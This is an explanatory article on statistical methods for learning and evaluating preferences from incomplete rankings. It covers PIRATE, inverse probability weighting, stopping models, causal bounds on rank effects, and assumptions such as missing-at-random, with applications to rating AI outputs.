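Migali and colleagues compared a simplified PIRATE with three established methods on artificial Plackett-Luce rankings. The simplified version has no margin of error or stopping test, and draws an arrow between two items whenever one wins more than half of their comparisons. Borda count ranks items by the share of all their comparisons they win. Rank Centrality simulates a random walk that tends to move from losers to winners, and ranks items by how often the walk visits them. The third fits a Bradley-Terry model to the pairs.

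In the first simulation, the data compared random pairs from ten items, and all four methods did about equally well. In the second, the data gave the order of the top three and the order of the bottom three of 15 items. Only PIRATE found the true order. The other methods still misordered some pairs, even in tests with millions of rankings.

Borda count is a reasonable method, but it can fail when missing comparisons depend on rank. In a constructed example, outputs A, B, C and D have weights of 100, 80, 10 and 1, and the file contains only comparisons of first place with second and third place with fourth. A usually meets B, which is nearly as good, and wins 59% of its comparisons. C usually meets D, which is much worse, and wins 82%. Borda count therefore ranks C above A, although A would win most direct comparisons with C if enough raters made them.

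The Bradley-Terry fit's failure is more surprising because it did well in earlier simulations, though those used fewer items and kept only one pair of ranks at a time. The failure suggests that the consistency hoped for in *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* does not extend to every rank-dependent rule.

PIRATE succeeds because it uses only the winner of each pair, which positional censoring doesn't change. Copeland's method has the same advantage, and with unlimited data it gives the same order as the simplified PIRATE. The simulations didn't include Copeland's method, so they don't show whether PIRATE improves on it.

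On real data, the differences were small. PIRATE learned the order of 25 popular films from viewers' ratings about as fast as the other methods. It did slightly better on the sushi rankings with the top-three and bottom-three rule, but there were too few rankings for a clear result.

### Where the guarantee ends

PIRATE's guarantee requires the pattern of missing comparisons to be independent of the ranking. A rater who always names three outputs meets this condition, as does one who stops after a random number. A rater who stops because the next two outputs seem almost equal violates it, because near-ties are more common in some rankings than in others.

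PIRATE may still find the right order in that case, because the better output wins more of the recorded comparisons if raters use the same threshold for every output. But PIRATE can fail if raters name some outputs more readily than others. In the earlier example of a fluent output A and a technical output B, most raters preferred B, but A won most of the recorded comparisons. PIRATE would put A first, and more data would only make that wrong order look more certain.

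The guarantee also fails if the missing comparisons depend on a particular output. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* gives the extreme example of a dataset that includes one item only when it ranks last, which makes that item look terrible however good it is. Something similar could happen with AI outputs if raters mention one model's answers only to complain about them.

*Robust Learning to Rank from Incomplete Rankings under Positional Censoring* (Migali, Genalti and colleagues) lists AI alignment and reward modelling among the fields where incomplete rankings arise. But PIRATE would be hard to use for training a reward model, because it requires many rankings of the same outputs and preference datasets often contain only one judgment per prompt. It also returns an order without scores. It would be better suited to ranking a few AI systems across thousands of prompts.

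### Weighting comparisons by their chance of being observed

Another approach, inverse probability weighting, gives more weight to comparisons that were unlikely to be recorded. A comparison that had a one in ten chance of being recorded counts ten times, to make up for similar comparisons that are missing. Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026) use this method in *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* to learn customers' tastes in wine.

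They assume that each item's chance of being visible to a customer depends only on its known features, and that the chance of observing a pair is the product of its two items' chances. If one wine is visible 80% of the time and another 10%, the pair has an 8% chance of being observed, so each recorded comparison between them counts 12.5 times. After accounting for these features, visibility must be unrelated to which wine the customer prefers.

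The three-output example violates that last assumption. Weighting treats both possible results for a pair the same, so it leaves the odds of A over C at 2 instead of the correct value of 4. Correcting the odds would require different weights for A's wins and C's wins, because the file keeps 24% of A's wins and 48% of C's. An analyst who sees only the file cannot directly estimate those percentages.

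Weighting addresses a different problem, in which popular items dominate the data. It isn't needed if the preference model is exactly right and visibility depends only on known features, because an unweighted fit then also approaches the true scores. When the model is only approximate, weighting keeps the most visible pairs from having too much influence on the fit.

Chen and colleagues used 311,089 transaction records from 23,721 customers of a Taiwanese online retailer. They grouped wines by region, grape and price, and counted each customer as preferring every category they had bought to every category they had not. This treats unbought wines as rejected, although the customer may never have seen them. It also makes the assumption about visibility hard to defend, because a comparison exists only if the customer bought one wine and not the other, which depends partly on what they like.

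The model was tested on predicting which new categories customers would buy on days held out of the training data. Recall is the share of the new categories customers bought that the model had recommended, and precision is the share of its recommendations that customers bought.

| Method | Recall, top 10 | Recall, top 40 | Precision, top 1 | Precision, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular categories | 7.6% | 19.9% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
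| Full model | 9.1% | 21.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| Wine features only | 3.8% | 11.1% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Customer similarity only | 3.4% | 11.1% | 1.3% | 1.1% |

The full model did somewhat better than recommending the same popular wines to everyone. The comparison didn't include a version without weighting, so the gain can't be credited to the weighting. Held-out purchases are also a poor test of the correction, because the retailer's promotions and search results influenced them too. A model could do well just by learning which wines customers tend to see.

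### Estimating when raters stop

Nakamura, Yano and Komaki (2019), in *Learning Partially Ranked Data Based on Graph Regularization*, estimate both people's preferences and when they stop ranking. Their method gives each complete order its own probabilities of stopping after one item, two items and so on. Stopping can therefore depend on the unseen part of a ranking, including on close calls if these are more common in some orders. But the method needs many stopping parameters, 48 for four outputs (which have 24 possible orders) and 360 for five.

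To make this manageable, the method assumes that similar orders have similar stopping probabilities. It connects any two orders that differ only by an exchange of neighbours, such as A, B, C, D and A, B, D, C, and adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\lambda\sum_{(R,R')}\lVert\phi_R-\phi_{R'}\rVert^2$$

Here $\phi_R$ lists the stopping probabilities for order *R*, and the sum covers all connected orders. Setting λ to zero lets each order's probabilities vary freely, while a very large λ makes them nearly the same across orders, so stopping becomes ignorable.

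For each stopped ranking, the fitting procedure estimates how likely each possible completion is under the current model. It then uses those estimates to update the preference model and the stopping probabilities, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving.

We can't tell from the data alone how stopping depends on the unseen part of a ranking, because the same stopping rate after "A, B" is possible whether or not raters who prefer D to C stop more often than the others. The penalty pulls the estimated stopping rates for the two possible completions toward each other, because the completions are neighbours. Evidence of a difference can only come from the preference model, which predicts how often raters put C ahead of D. If that model is wrong, its errors may appear in the estimates as a stopping pattern.

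Nakamura and colleagues tested the method on 100 artificial datasets, each containing 1,000 rankings of five items. Each ranking was either complete or cut to its first choice. They compared the method with an older one that assumes comparisons are missing at random.

In the first test, rankings followed a Mallows model, and complete lists agreed with the consensus order either more or less closely than rankings in the whole population did. The new method recovered the distribution of complete rankings better than the older one. Its flexibility made it do worse when data were missing at random.

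The second test mixed two equally large groups with different tastes. When one group supplied 70% of the complete lists, the new method again recovered the complete rankings better. At 60%, it was better at predicting the recorded lists and at identifying which group a ranking came from, but not at recovering the complete rankings. In both tests, the penalty improved predictions of the recorded lists, but its effect on the estimated complete rankings was smaller and less consistent.

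Nakamura and colleagues also used 15,549 ballots from the American Psychological Association's 1980 election, which had five candidates. About a third were complete, and more than a third named only one candidate. The new method predicted held-out ballots about as well as the older one when trained on 100 or 500 ballots, and better when trained on 1,000 or more. The penalty helped with small samples but made little difference with 5,000 ballots or more.

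The older method in the comparison used the same stopping probabilities for every voter, so it would also do badly if stopping depended only on the recorded first choice. That missingness would still be ignorable, so the comparison doesn't show that the missing choices depended on unseen preferences.

The method also becomes impractical for long rankings. Nine outputs have 362,880 possible orders, each with its own stopping probabilities. Nakamura and colleagues did not try to make the calculation efficient, but they suggest working with partly completed rankings instead of full ones.

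## What do incomplete rankings reveal about the effect of a change?

Incomplete rankings usually give only a range for the effect of a change. An analyst fills in each missing rank twice, once with the best value it could have and once with the worst, and the two results bound how much the change could have helped or hurt. The range is sometimes narrow enough to show that a new model version is better, but often it is too wide.

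### Two rankings per rater, one of them unseen

Suppose a developer wants to know whether raters prefer the outputs of a new model version. Each rater ranks four outputs for the same prompt. Output A comes from the developer's model, and B, C and D come from other systems. A coin toss decides whether A comes from the old version or the new one.

Statisticians analyse such experiments in terms of potential outcomes, the results that would follow from each possible treatment. Every rater has two potential rankings, one for each version of A, and the effect of the change on that rater is the difference between them. We see only one of the two rankings. But because chance decided which version each rater saw, the two groups of raters should be alike on average, and the difference between their rankings estimates the average effect. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar apply the same idea to pairs, treating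 the prompt and two outputs as the treatment and the rater's choice as the outcome.

*Causal Inference with Ranking Data* extends potential outcomes to whole rankings. It assumes that raters don't influence one another and that the treatment takes only one form. The second assumption may not hold for language models, which can write a different output each time. Showing every rater the same output from each of two model versions tests only those two outputs. To test the versions themselves, the developer should generate new outputs for each rater.

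Raters' standards can change over time, which can distort the simpler method of comparing ratings from before and after a release. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) tracked anonymous battles between fixed pairs of models. On English prompts, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 1.5 percentage points a month. At that rate, an unchanged model would seem noticeably worse after six months.

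### Average rank effects and pairwise effects

The average rank effect is the change in an output's mean rank. If $R_A(1)$ is A's rank with the new version and $R_A(0)$ is its rank with the old one, the effect is

$$\tau_A=E[R_A(1)]-E[R_A(0)]$$

Since rank 1 is best, a negative number is an improvement. In a constructed example, raters give complete rankings:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Mean rank of A |
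|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 50% | 20% | 15% | 15% | 1.95 |
| Old version | 30% | 20% | 25% | 25% | 2.45 |

The new version moves A up by half a place, so the average rank effect is −0.5.

The pairwise effect is the change in the probability that one output ranks above another:

$$\tau_{AB}=P(A\text{ above }B\text{ with the new version})-P(A\text{ above }B\text{ with the old version})$$

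Here a positive number is an improvement for A. The two effects are related because an output's rank is one plus the number of outputs that beat it. If A's new version beats B 20 percentage points more often, and beats C and D 15 points more often each, its mean rank falls by 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.5.

When A moves up, the other outputs must move down by the same total, even though nobody changed them. A worse average rank for B therefore doesn't mean that B got worse. The pairwise effect between B and C is a useful check, since it should be close to zero unless A affects how raters see the other two.

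With complete rankings and random assignment, the data determine both effects, apart from sampling error. If raters instead chose which version to use, and we assumed nothing about why, the pairwise effect could lie anywhere in a range 100 points wide that always includes zero, even with complete rankings.

Mandel and Rodan (2026), in *Bounding Causal Effects for Ordinal Outcomes Under Positive Dependence*, object to averaging ordered categories such as cancer stages, because the distances between them have no clear meaning. The objection is weaker for ranks, because a rank shows how many outputs were placed higher. But an average rank treats a move from fourth to third as equal to a move from second to first, and a developer may care much more about reaching first place.

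Another possible measure is the share of raters who would rank A higher with the new version. Even complete rankings only put limits on this share, because no rater ranks both versions. In the example, the new version comes first 20 percentage points more often, so at least 20% of raters must rank A higher with it. At most 70% can, because the other 30% would have put the old version first. An average gain of half a place could therefore mean that a fifth of raters are happier and nobody is less happy, or that most are happier and nearly a third are much less happy.

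*Causal Interpretation of Regressions With Ranks* (Lei, 2024) defines an effect with a confusingly similar name, the "rank average treatment effect", which ranks people against one another. It is the chance that a random treated person's outcome is at least as high as a random untreated person's, minus one half.

*Causal Inference with Ranking Data* first estimates its two effects using complete rankings from a survey about the 2018 police shooting of Stephon Clark in Sacramento. Respondents ranked seven parties by their responsibility for Clark's death, and some first read about earlier police violence in the city. The original study used a Plackett-Luce model and concluded that this information shifted blame towards the police. In the new analysis of average ranks, only the mayor's position clearly changed, by about 0.14 of a place. Since different measures can lead to different conclusions,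 a developer should choose one before seeing the results.

### Why deleting the gaps misleads

Now suppose the same raters name only their best two outputs, in order. A's rank is missing for 30% of raters who saw the new version and 50% of those who saw the old one. Deleting these raters and averaging the rest gives mean ranks of 1.29 for the new version and 1.40 for the old, so the estimated effect is −0.11, less than a quarter of the true −0.5.

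The causal diagram in *Causal Inference with Ranking Data* shows where the bias comes from. The treatment affects whether the rater names the output, which in turn affects the output's rank. A hidden factor, such as how appealing the rater finds the output, affects both naming and rank. Random assignment makes the original groups alike, but the treatment influences who names the output, so the groups may no longer be comparable after deleting the raters who didn't name it.

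Deletion can even make an improvement look like a setback. In a constructed example, 30% of raters put both the old and new versions of A first, 40% put the old version third and the new version second, and the remaining 30% put both last. Nobody ranks the new version lower, and the true effect is −0.4. But only the first group names the old version, so its mean recorded rank is 1. The first two groups both name the new version, so its mean recorded rank is 1.57, and after deletion it appears more than half a place worse.

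The diagram comes from a study of elections, in which the treatment was a candidate's place on the ballot. If the treatment were a new model version, the diagram would also need a direct arrow from the treatment to the rank, because a better output can rise from second to first among raters who would have named it anyway. The bounds in the next part allow for this direct effect.

### Filling the gaps with the best and worst ranks

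If a rater names the best *k* of *J* outputs and leaves A out, A's rank must lie between *k* + 1 and *J*. With two of four outputs named, it is third or fourth. To find the most favourable effect for the new version, the analyst fills in third for everyone who left the new version out and fourth for everyone who left the old version out. Doing the reverse gives the least favourable effect:

$$\tau_A\in\left[\bar R_1^{\text{best}}-\bar R_0^{\text{worst}},\;\bar R_1^{\text{worst}}-\bar R_0^{\text{best}}\right]$$

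The bars stand for mean ranks after filling the gaps, with 1 for the new version and 0 for the old.

| | First | Second | Unranked | Mean if unranked is third | Mean if unranked is fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 50% | 20% | 30% | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Old version | 30% | 20% | 50% | 2.2 | 2.7 |

The effect is therefore between 1.8 − 2.7 = −0.9 and 2.1 − 2.2 = −0.1. The new version ranks better on average, by between 0.1 and 0.9 places. The estimate from deletion, −0.11, is close to the smallest improvement in that range.

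These bounds are sharp because the true effect could equal either end. The effect is −0.9 if every rater who left A out would have put the new version third or the old version fourth. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) describes sharpness similarly for the mean of any partly missing outcome, where every other valid range must contain the sharp one.

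*Causal Inference with Ranking Data* lists a second assumption, that the average effect is positive, but the paper's formula doesn't need it. The two ways of filling the gaps already cover every possible rank, whichever direction the effect takes. Using the assumption would have cut off each range at zero, yet many of the published ranges include both negative and positive values. The paper also writes the assumption confusingly as $\tau_j>0$, which means a worse rank under its own definition, although elsewhere it describes lower values as positive effects.

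The width of the range depends on how many raters leave the output unranked and how many places it could then occupy. If everyone ranks *k* outputs, the width is *J* − *k* − 1 times the sum of the two groups' unranked shares. In the example, this is 1 × (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.8. If raters instead ranked their best two from ten outputs, an unranked output could be anywhere from third to tenth. The same percentages would then give a range from −3.9 to 1.7, and we could no longer tell whether the new version was better.

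### How much does "unranked means worse" contribute?

The bounds assume that anything left out ranks below everything named. This assumption fails for skipped outputs, although *Causal Inference with Ranking Data* states that it always holds because of the nature of rankings. When outputs are skipped, even the recorded ranks are only relative, so an output recorded as first could really be third.

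| A's record | Possible ranks if unranked means worse | Possible ranks if raters skipped two outputs |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Second | 2 | 2 to 4 |
| Unranked | 3 or 4 | 1 to 4 |

With the same percentages as before, the new version's mean rank could now be anywhere from 1.2 to 3.5, and the old version's from 1.2 to 3.7, so the effect lies between −2.5 and 2.3.

Without data, the effect of a change on the rank of one of four outputs could be anywhere from −3 to 3, a range of 6 places. The recorded choices alone narrow this range to 4.8 places, and adding the assumption that unranked outputs are worse than ranked ones narrows it to 0.8. Most of the apparent precision therefore depends on what raters meant by leaving an output unranked. An interface can make the assumption much safer by asking raters to mark outputs they couldn't judge.

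### Bounds for a pairwise effect

For a pairwise effect, the analyst fills in missing comparisons instead of missing ranks. In a top-2 ranking, the order of A and B is missing only when the rater names neither. Suppose the raters in the example compared them as follows:

| | A above B | B above A | Neither named |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Old version | 40% | 45% | 15% |

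A's chance of beating B is between 60% and 70% with the new version, and between 40% and 55% with the old one. The pairwise effect is therefore at least 60 − 55 = 5 points and at most 70 − 40 = 30 points. This range is 25 points wide, which is the sum of the two missing shares, 10% and 15%.

These missing comparisons also account for 0.25 of the 0.8 places of uncertainty about A's average rank, and the comparisons with C and D account for the rest. When raters seldom name an output, the range for its average rank can be wide even though the range for its comparison with a popular rival is narrow. A pairwise effect can therefore be a better choice when the developer mainly wants to beat one competitor that raters usually name.

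### Several outputs at once

Outputs that a rater leaves unranked can't all take their best possible ranks at once. If a rater ranks only A and B, as the top two of four outputs, either C or D could be third, but the other must then be fourth. The range for each is correct, but a report that lists the most favourable value from both describes a ranking that no rater could give.

Ranks always add up to the same total, so the true average rank effects of all four outputs must add up to zero. Under the top-2 rule, however, the four most favourable effects add up to −2 and the four least favourable to 2, so the outputs cannot all have their most favourable effects at once, or all their least favourable. To draw conclusions about several outputs together, an analyst has to fill in whole rankings, giving each unused rank to exactly one output. Whole rankings are also needed to draw conclusions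 about several pairs together. If a rater names only A, then B could beat C, C could beat D or D could beat B, but not all three in the same ranking.

*The Missing Corner* (2026) studies a similar problem with two yes-or-no outcomes. If 70% of people have one outcome and 60% have the other, between 30% and 60% must have both. Data from different settings may narrow that range further, and each setting may require a different overlap. Two averages can then be impossible together even though each is within its own sharp range.

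### Adding sampling uncertainty

So far, the percentages have been exact, as they would be with unlimited raters. In a real experiment, sampling error makes both ends of the range uncertain. With 200 raters in each group, the end at −0.1 has a standard error of 0.11, and adding 95% margins to both ends widens the range from [−0.9, −0.1] to about [−1.12, 0.12]. The widened range would exclude zero with about 940 raters per group. These margins are designed to cover the whole range, but Guido Imbens and Charles Manski showed in 2004 that covering only the true effect requires smaller ones. In this example, about 660 raters per group would then be enough to exclude zero.

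More raters would reduce the sampling error but not the gap between the upper and lower bounds. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that such identification problems are often a bigger difficulty than sampling error. In the six-candidate simulations in *Causal Inference with Ranking Data*, increasing the number of voters from 250 to 2,500 barely changed the width of the bounds, but letting voters rank more candidates narrowed them. The bounds were also narrower for popular candidates, because voters left them out less often.

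Sampling error can still change many conclusions. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which tests how well AI models predict individual people's answers, gives each missing model answer both the smallest and the largest possible error. The resulting ranges excluded zero in 256 of 270 comparisons, but in only 102 once the analysis included sampling error from the choice of participants.

### The Oakland ballot experiment

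*Causal Inference with Ranking Data* tests its bounds mainly with a survey experiment on the 2022 mayoral election in Oakland, California. Before the election, respondents saw the ten candidates in random order and ranked up to three, following the city's rules. A separate question required them to rank all ten. The treatment for each candidate was appearing first on the list. Of 253 respondents, 169 passed four attention checks.

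The range for the average rank effect included zero for all ten candidates. The paper takes this to suggest that appearing first did not improve anyone's average rank, but the ranges are too wide to show that. If everyone names three of ten candidates, the average candidate is missing from 70% of rankings and could be anywhere from fourth to tenth in each of those. The effect is a difference between two such averages, so its range would be 8.4 places wide and could include zero even if the effect were large.

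The complete rankings provide better evidence. They showed a statistically significant effect for only one candidate, Sheng Thao, whose range from the shorter rankings had included zero. The two results don't conflict, because a range that includes zero doesn't rule out an effect. But with ten positions and only 169 respondents, about 17 people saw any given candidate first, so the complete rankings could also have missed moderate effects.

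The paper examines "order-rankers", people who would name a candidate only when that candidate appeared first. The average effect of appearing first among order-rankers equals the overall effect divided by their share of respondents, if two assumptions hold. The first, monotonicity, is that appearing first never makes anyone leave a candidate out. The second is that position doesn't change the candidate's rank among people who would always or never name the candidate. The second assumption is hard to believe when the change is a new model version, because a better output should also rank higher among raters who would have named it anyway.

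For five of the ten candidates, respondents were less likely to name the candidate when that candidate was in first position than in a later one. This contradicts monotonicity, so the paper gives no order-ranker estimate for those five. This pattern may be partly due to chance. If position had no effect on whether people name a candidate, random variation would still produce a drop for about half of the candidates, and with groups of only 17, those drops could be sizeable.

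The other five order-ranker ranges all included zero, but the formula makes them wider than necessary. In the four-output example, 50% of raters name the old version and 70% name the new one, so order-rankers would make up 20% of the total. Dividing by 20% and removing impossible values gives a range from −3 to −0.5. But every order-ranker moves A from third or fourth place into the top two, a gain of at least one place, so the range could stop at −1. The formula gives a wider range because its worst case also lets A fall among raters who never name it, which the second assumption rules out.

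The published version of the study, *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates* (Atsusaka, 2024), estimated average ranks from the complete rankings instead of using bounds. It covers 258 respondents in Oakland and 354 in Alaska, who ranked candidates for the US House and Senate. Of 264 effects of ballot position on average ranks or on the chance of being named, 240 were not statistically significant.

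The Alaska results raise doubts about treating complete rankings as people's true preferences. Some respondents seemed to fill in the grid in a pattern, such as a straight diagonal, regardless of who the candidates were. With four candidates in random order, sincere answers should produce each of the 24 patterns about 4% of the time. According to the *Online Appendix for “Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates”*, the two diagonals together made up 36% of complete rankings in both races, rather than the expected 8% or so. Requiring people to finish a ranking removes the gaps, but some of the added ranks may not reflect their preferences.

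### Have these bounds been used for AI outputs?

No published study appears to apply these bounds to human rankings of AI outputs. The nearest method, in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026), estimates rankings of language models without assuming a Bradley-Terry model. It gives a single estimate instead of a range by assuming that every pair has some chance of being compared and that labels are missing at random. According to the paper, the data alone may not determine the ranking if either assumption fails.

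*PRISM-X* (2026) has the design closest to the four-output example. Each participant talked to and ranked four models: a base model and three adapted to human preferences in different ways. The experiment randomised the models' positions on the screen, but every participant judged the same four models. To measure the effect of an update, a developer could keep three of the models fixed and randomly assign each participant the old or new version of the fourth. If participants named only their top two, the bounds would apply directly.

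The bounds are easier to use with typical AI data than PIRATE, which needs many rankings of the same outputs. The bounds only require averages over raters, so each rater can judge a different prompt as long as the version shown is random. If each rater judges several prompts, the analyst should treat all of a rater's rankings as one unit when calculating the margins of error.

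## Which assumptions narrow the bounds?

Bounds become narrower when an analyst assumes something about the raters who didn't answer. A strong enough assumption gives a single number. But equally simple assumptions can give very different numbers, and the recorded answers rarely show which assumption is right.

In a constructed example, raters answer 60% of the comparisons between outputs A and B, and A wins 83.3% of those. Recorded wins for A then make up 50% of all comparisons and recorded wins for B 10%, while 40% have no answer. If A would win a share *m* of the unanswered comparisons, its overall win rate is

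$$0.50+0.40\,m$$

The table shows what different assumptions about *m* imply, including how many of the raters who prefer each output must have answered.

| Assumption | *m* | A's overall win rate | Answered, of those who prefer A | Answered, of those who prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0.50 to 0.90 | 56–100% | 20–100% |
| Missing at random | 0.833 | 0.833 | 60% | 60% |
| Coin flips | 0.5 | 0.70 | 71% | 33% |
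| Within 0.1 of an even split | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.66 to 0.74 | 68–76% | 29–38% |

Assuming that unanswered comparisons would split evenly between A and B implies that raters who prefer A are more than twice as likely to answer as those who prefer B, so the assumption is not neutral.

The range in the first row requires only that the recorded answers are correct and that raters who didn't answer would pick one output if they had to. Misclicks would violate the first assumption, and repeating some comparisons would help reveal them. Even with this wide range, A wins at least half of the comparisons.

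### Assuming that silence is unrelated to preference

The missing-at-random assumption gives 0.833 because it implies that raters who didn't answer have the same preferences as those who did. This would be true if a faulty page lost 40% of the answers at random, but not if raters who prefer B are more hesitant to answer, or if raters skip close comparisons.

A weaker version assumes only that silence is unrelated to preference within each group of comparisons. Suppose half of the comparisons involve short prompts, where raters answer 80% of the time and prefer A in 90% of their answers. The other half involve long prompts, where raters answer 40% of the time and prefer A in 70% of their answers. Together, these groups produce the 60% response rate and 83.3% win rate above. Under the weaker assumption, A's overall win rate is the average of 90% and 70%, or 80%.

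The file can therefore give reasons to doubt the simple version, but it can't show that the grouped version is right, because every group is missing its silent raters' preferences. The other main assumption in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* is that every pair has some chance of being compared. The paper notes that a developer can guarantee this by randomising which pairs raters see, but that doesn't control whether they answer. A developer could test the assumption about silent raters by getting choices from a random sample of them, provided those choices reflect their real preferences.

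Assuming that data are missing at random can narrow the bounds, but it can also lead to wrong conclusions if the assumption is false. *What Unlinked Aggregates Still Prove* compares recommendation systems when some purchases can't be linked to the recommendations that users saw. When the missing links were random, dropping the unlinked users identified the better system in at least 99% of tests. In an extreme case that kept only the users whose purchases most favoured one of the two systems, dropping the rest gave a confident but wrong answer in 66 of 132 tests.

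Extra data can sometimes replace the assumption. In the same study, the shop could still count how many users bought each item. With half of the links missing at random, these counts narrowed the average range from 0.85 to 0.25 in the smaller of two groups of shoppers. Ranges found this way are valid whatever the reason for the missing links, but most were still too wide to settle a close comparison. When both systems personalised their recommendations, the counts settled 14 of 168 comparisons in the smaller group and none of 81 in the larger.

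### Assuming a near-even split

The coin-flip assumption is right if silent raters see no difference between A and B and would pick at random, or if they have slight preferences that happen to cancel out. Knowing that a rater was unsure supports a near-even split only if silence is unrelated to which output the rater finds slightly better.

Suppose raters hesitate to name B, as with the technical answer in the earlier example. In the threshold model, a true win rate of 60% for A, with thresholds of 0.41 for A and 1.79 for B, reproduces the recorded answers exactly. A would then win only 25% of the unanswered comparisons.

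Equal thresholds don't guarantee an even split of the unanswered comparisons either. The Rao-Kupper model fits the same answers with a threshold and a score gap that are both 1.10, which implies that A would win 62.5% of these comparisons and 75% overall. This is because more of the raters who answer "unsure" lean towards A than towards B. With 40% of comparisons unanswered, "unsure" must include some raters with a noticeable preference.

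A more cautious analyst can let *m* differ from one half by up to *d*. A's overall win rate is then

$$0.70\pm0.4d$$

With *d* = 0.1, the range is [0.66, 0.74], which excludes the Rao-Kupper model's 0.75. A *d* of 0.125 would include it, and a *d* of 0.5 gives back the full range. The assumption holds only if the silent raters' leanings nearly cancel out. The right *d* can't be determined from the recorded answers, which are consistent with every value of *m*, but it could be estimated from the choices of a random sample of silent raters.

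Another option is to start from missing at random and limit how far the silent raters can differ from the others. Patrick Kline and Andres Santos proposed such a limit in 2013, and *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) uses it for people who don't answer surveys. For a yes-or-no outcome, it caps the difference between the silent raters' probability of a yes and the other raters' probability, as *Assessing Sensitivity to IV Exclusion and Exogeneity without First Stage Monotonicity* (2026) explains in a related setting. A cap of 0 allows no difference, and a cap of 1 imposes no restriction. In the example, a cap of 0.1 gives a range from 0.79 to 0.87.

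That range doesn't overlap with [0.66, 0.74], although both allow a departure of 0.1. The starting point matters more here than the size of the departure, so an analyst who isn't sure why raters were silent should report both ranges.

The limit can also apply to how much a rater's preference affects the decision to answer. The marginal sensitivity model, described in *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (2017), places this limit on the odds of answering. In the example, the overall odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If the odds for raters who prefer A and for those who prefer B can each differ from 1.5 by at most a factor of 2, A's win rate is between 0.77 and 0.87. An even split between A and B among the raters who didn't answer would require a factor of 3.

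### Raters who answer only under treatment

An analyst can also apply monotonicity, one of the assumptions behind the order-ranker estimates in the Oakland experiment, to pairwise comparisons. Suppose the figures above come from raters who saw A first, and that among other raters, who saw A second, 40% chose A, 5% chose B and 55% didn't answer. Monotonicity here means that anyone who would answer when A comes second would also answer when A comes first. It implies that 15% of raters answer only when A comes first.

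Monotonicity alone doesn't narrow the range for the average effect. Showing A first could still change its win rate by anything from −45 to +50 percentage points, because we don't know what the silent raters prefer. The other order-ranker assumption, called the exclusion restriction, accounts for most of the narrowing. It rules out an average effect on the preferences of raters who always answer or of those who never do.

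The appendix to *Causal Inference with Ranking Data* shows how the two assumptions fit together. It writes the average effect as a weighted sum over four groups:

$$\tau=\pi_o\tau_o+\pi_a\tau_a+\pi_n\tau_n+\pi_d\tau_d$$

Each π is a group's share of raters, and each τ with a subscript is the average effect in that group. The subscripts stand for raters who answer only under treatment (*o*), always (*a*), never (*n*), and only without treatment (*d*). Monotonicity removes the *d* term, and the exclusion restriction removes the *a* and *n* terms. This leaves $\tau=\pi_o\tau_o$, so dividing the overall average effect $\tau$ by $\pi_o$ gives $\tau_o$. Dividing by a small share also magnifies any error in $\tau$.

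In the example, raters who always answer account for 40 of A's 50 points and 5 of B's 10. The other 15% of raters therefore split 10 to 5 in favour of A when A comes first. We don't know what they would prefer when A comes second, so the effect on this group is between −33 and +67 points. The average effect over all raters is 15% of that, or between −5 and +10 points.

The exclusion restriction is plausible if the raters who always answer read both outputs carefully and judge them on content. It fails if being first makes an output look better to those raters.

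Data can contradict these assumptions but not confirm them. Monotonicity looks doubtful if fewer raters answer under treatment, as happened with five of the Oakland candidates. A 15-point rise in the response rate doesn't prove monotonicity, because 20% of raters could have started answering while 5% stopped. If both assumptions hold, recorded wins for either output also can't fall under treatment, except by chance.

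A small payment for answering suits this method better. If raters get the same amount for either choice, the payment shouldn't change which output they prefer. Suppose 60% answer when paid and 45% when unpaid, with the same splits as before. Among raters who answer only when paid, 67% prefer A, compared with 89% of those who answer for free. If at most 67% of the remaining 40% prefer A, its overall win rate is at most 0.77 instead of 0.90. That assumption is reasonable if more reluctant raters tend to prefer B, but payment could also encourage careless guesses that make the reluctant raters look more evenly split than they are.

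### Predictions as weak shadow variables

An AI model can read the outputs in an unanswered comparison and predict which one the rater would prefer. Treating these predictions as answers would add the model's errors to the data. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, by Hongyu Chen, David Simchi-Levi and Ruoxuan Xiong, uses such predictions more cautiously, as weak shadow variables.

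A weak shadow variable is recorded for every case. Among cases with the same true outcome and the same known characteristics, it must be unrelated to whether the outcome is missing. In the example, when raters prefer A, an AI grader must pick A equally often whether or not the raters answered, and the same must hold when they prefer B. The grader doesn't have to be accurate or unbiased.

Suppose the grader picks A in 80% of the answered comparisons that A won, in 30% of those that B won, and in 60% of the unanswered ones. Under the key condition,

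$$0.8m+0.3(1-m)=0.6$$

so *m* is 0.6 and A's overall win rate is 0.74. The grader also provides a check on missing at random. It picks A in 72% of answered comparisons but only 60% of unanswered ones, so missing at random and the key condition can't both be true.

With more possible outcomes, there may be no unique solution. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong then use linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. For each outcome *y*, let $w(y)$ be the number of unanswered cases per answered case. The constraints are

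$$\sum_y\alpha(f,y)\,w(y)=\beta(f),\qquad w(y)\ge0$$

for each possible prediction *f*. Here $\alpha(f,y)$ is the share of all cases that have prediction *f* and recorded outcome *y*, and $\beta(f)$ is the share that have prediction *f* and no recorded outcome. A computer finds the weights that give the lowest possible average outcome, then those that give the highest. Without predictions, the only constraint is the total number of missing outcomes, which gives the usual best-case and worst-case bounds.

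Older shadow-variable methods also require completeness, meaning the predictions must separate the possible outcomes well enough to give a unique solution. A yes-or-no prediction can do this for a choice between A and B but not for a five-point rating. The new method is called "weak" because it doesn't require completeness, and it gives a range when completeness fails.

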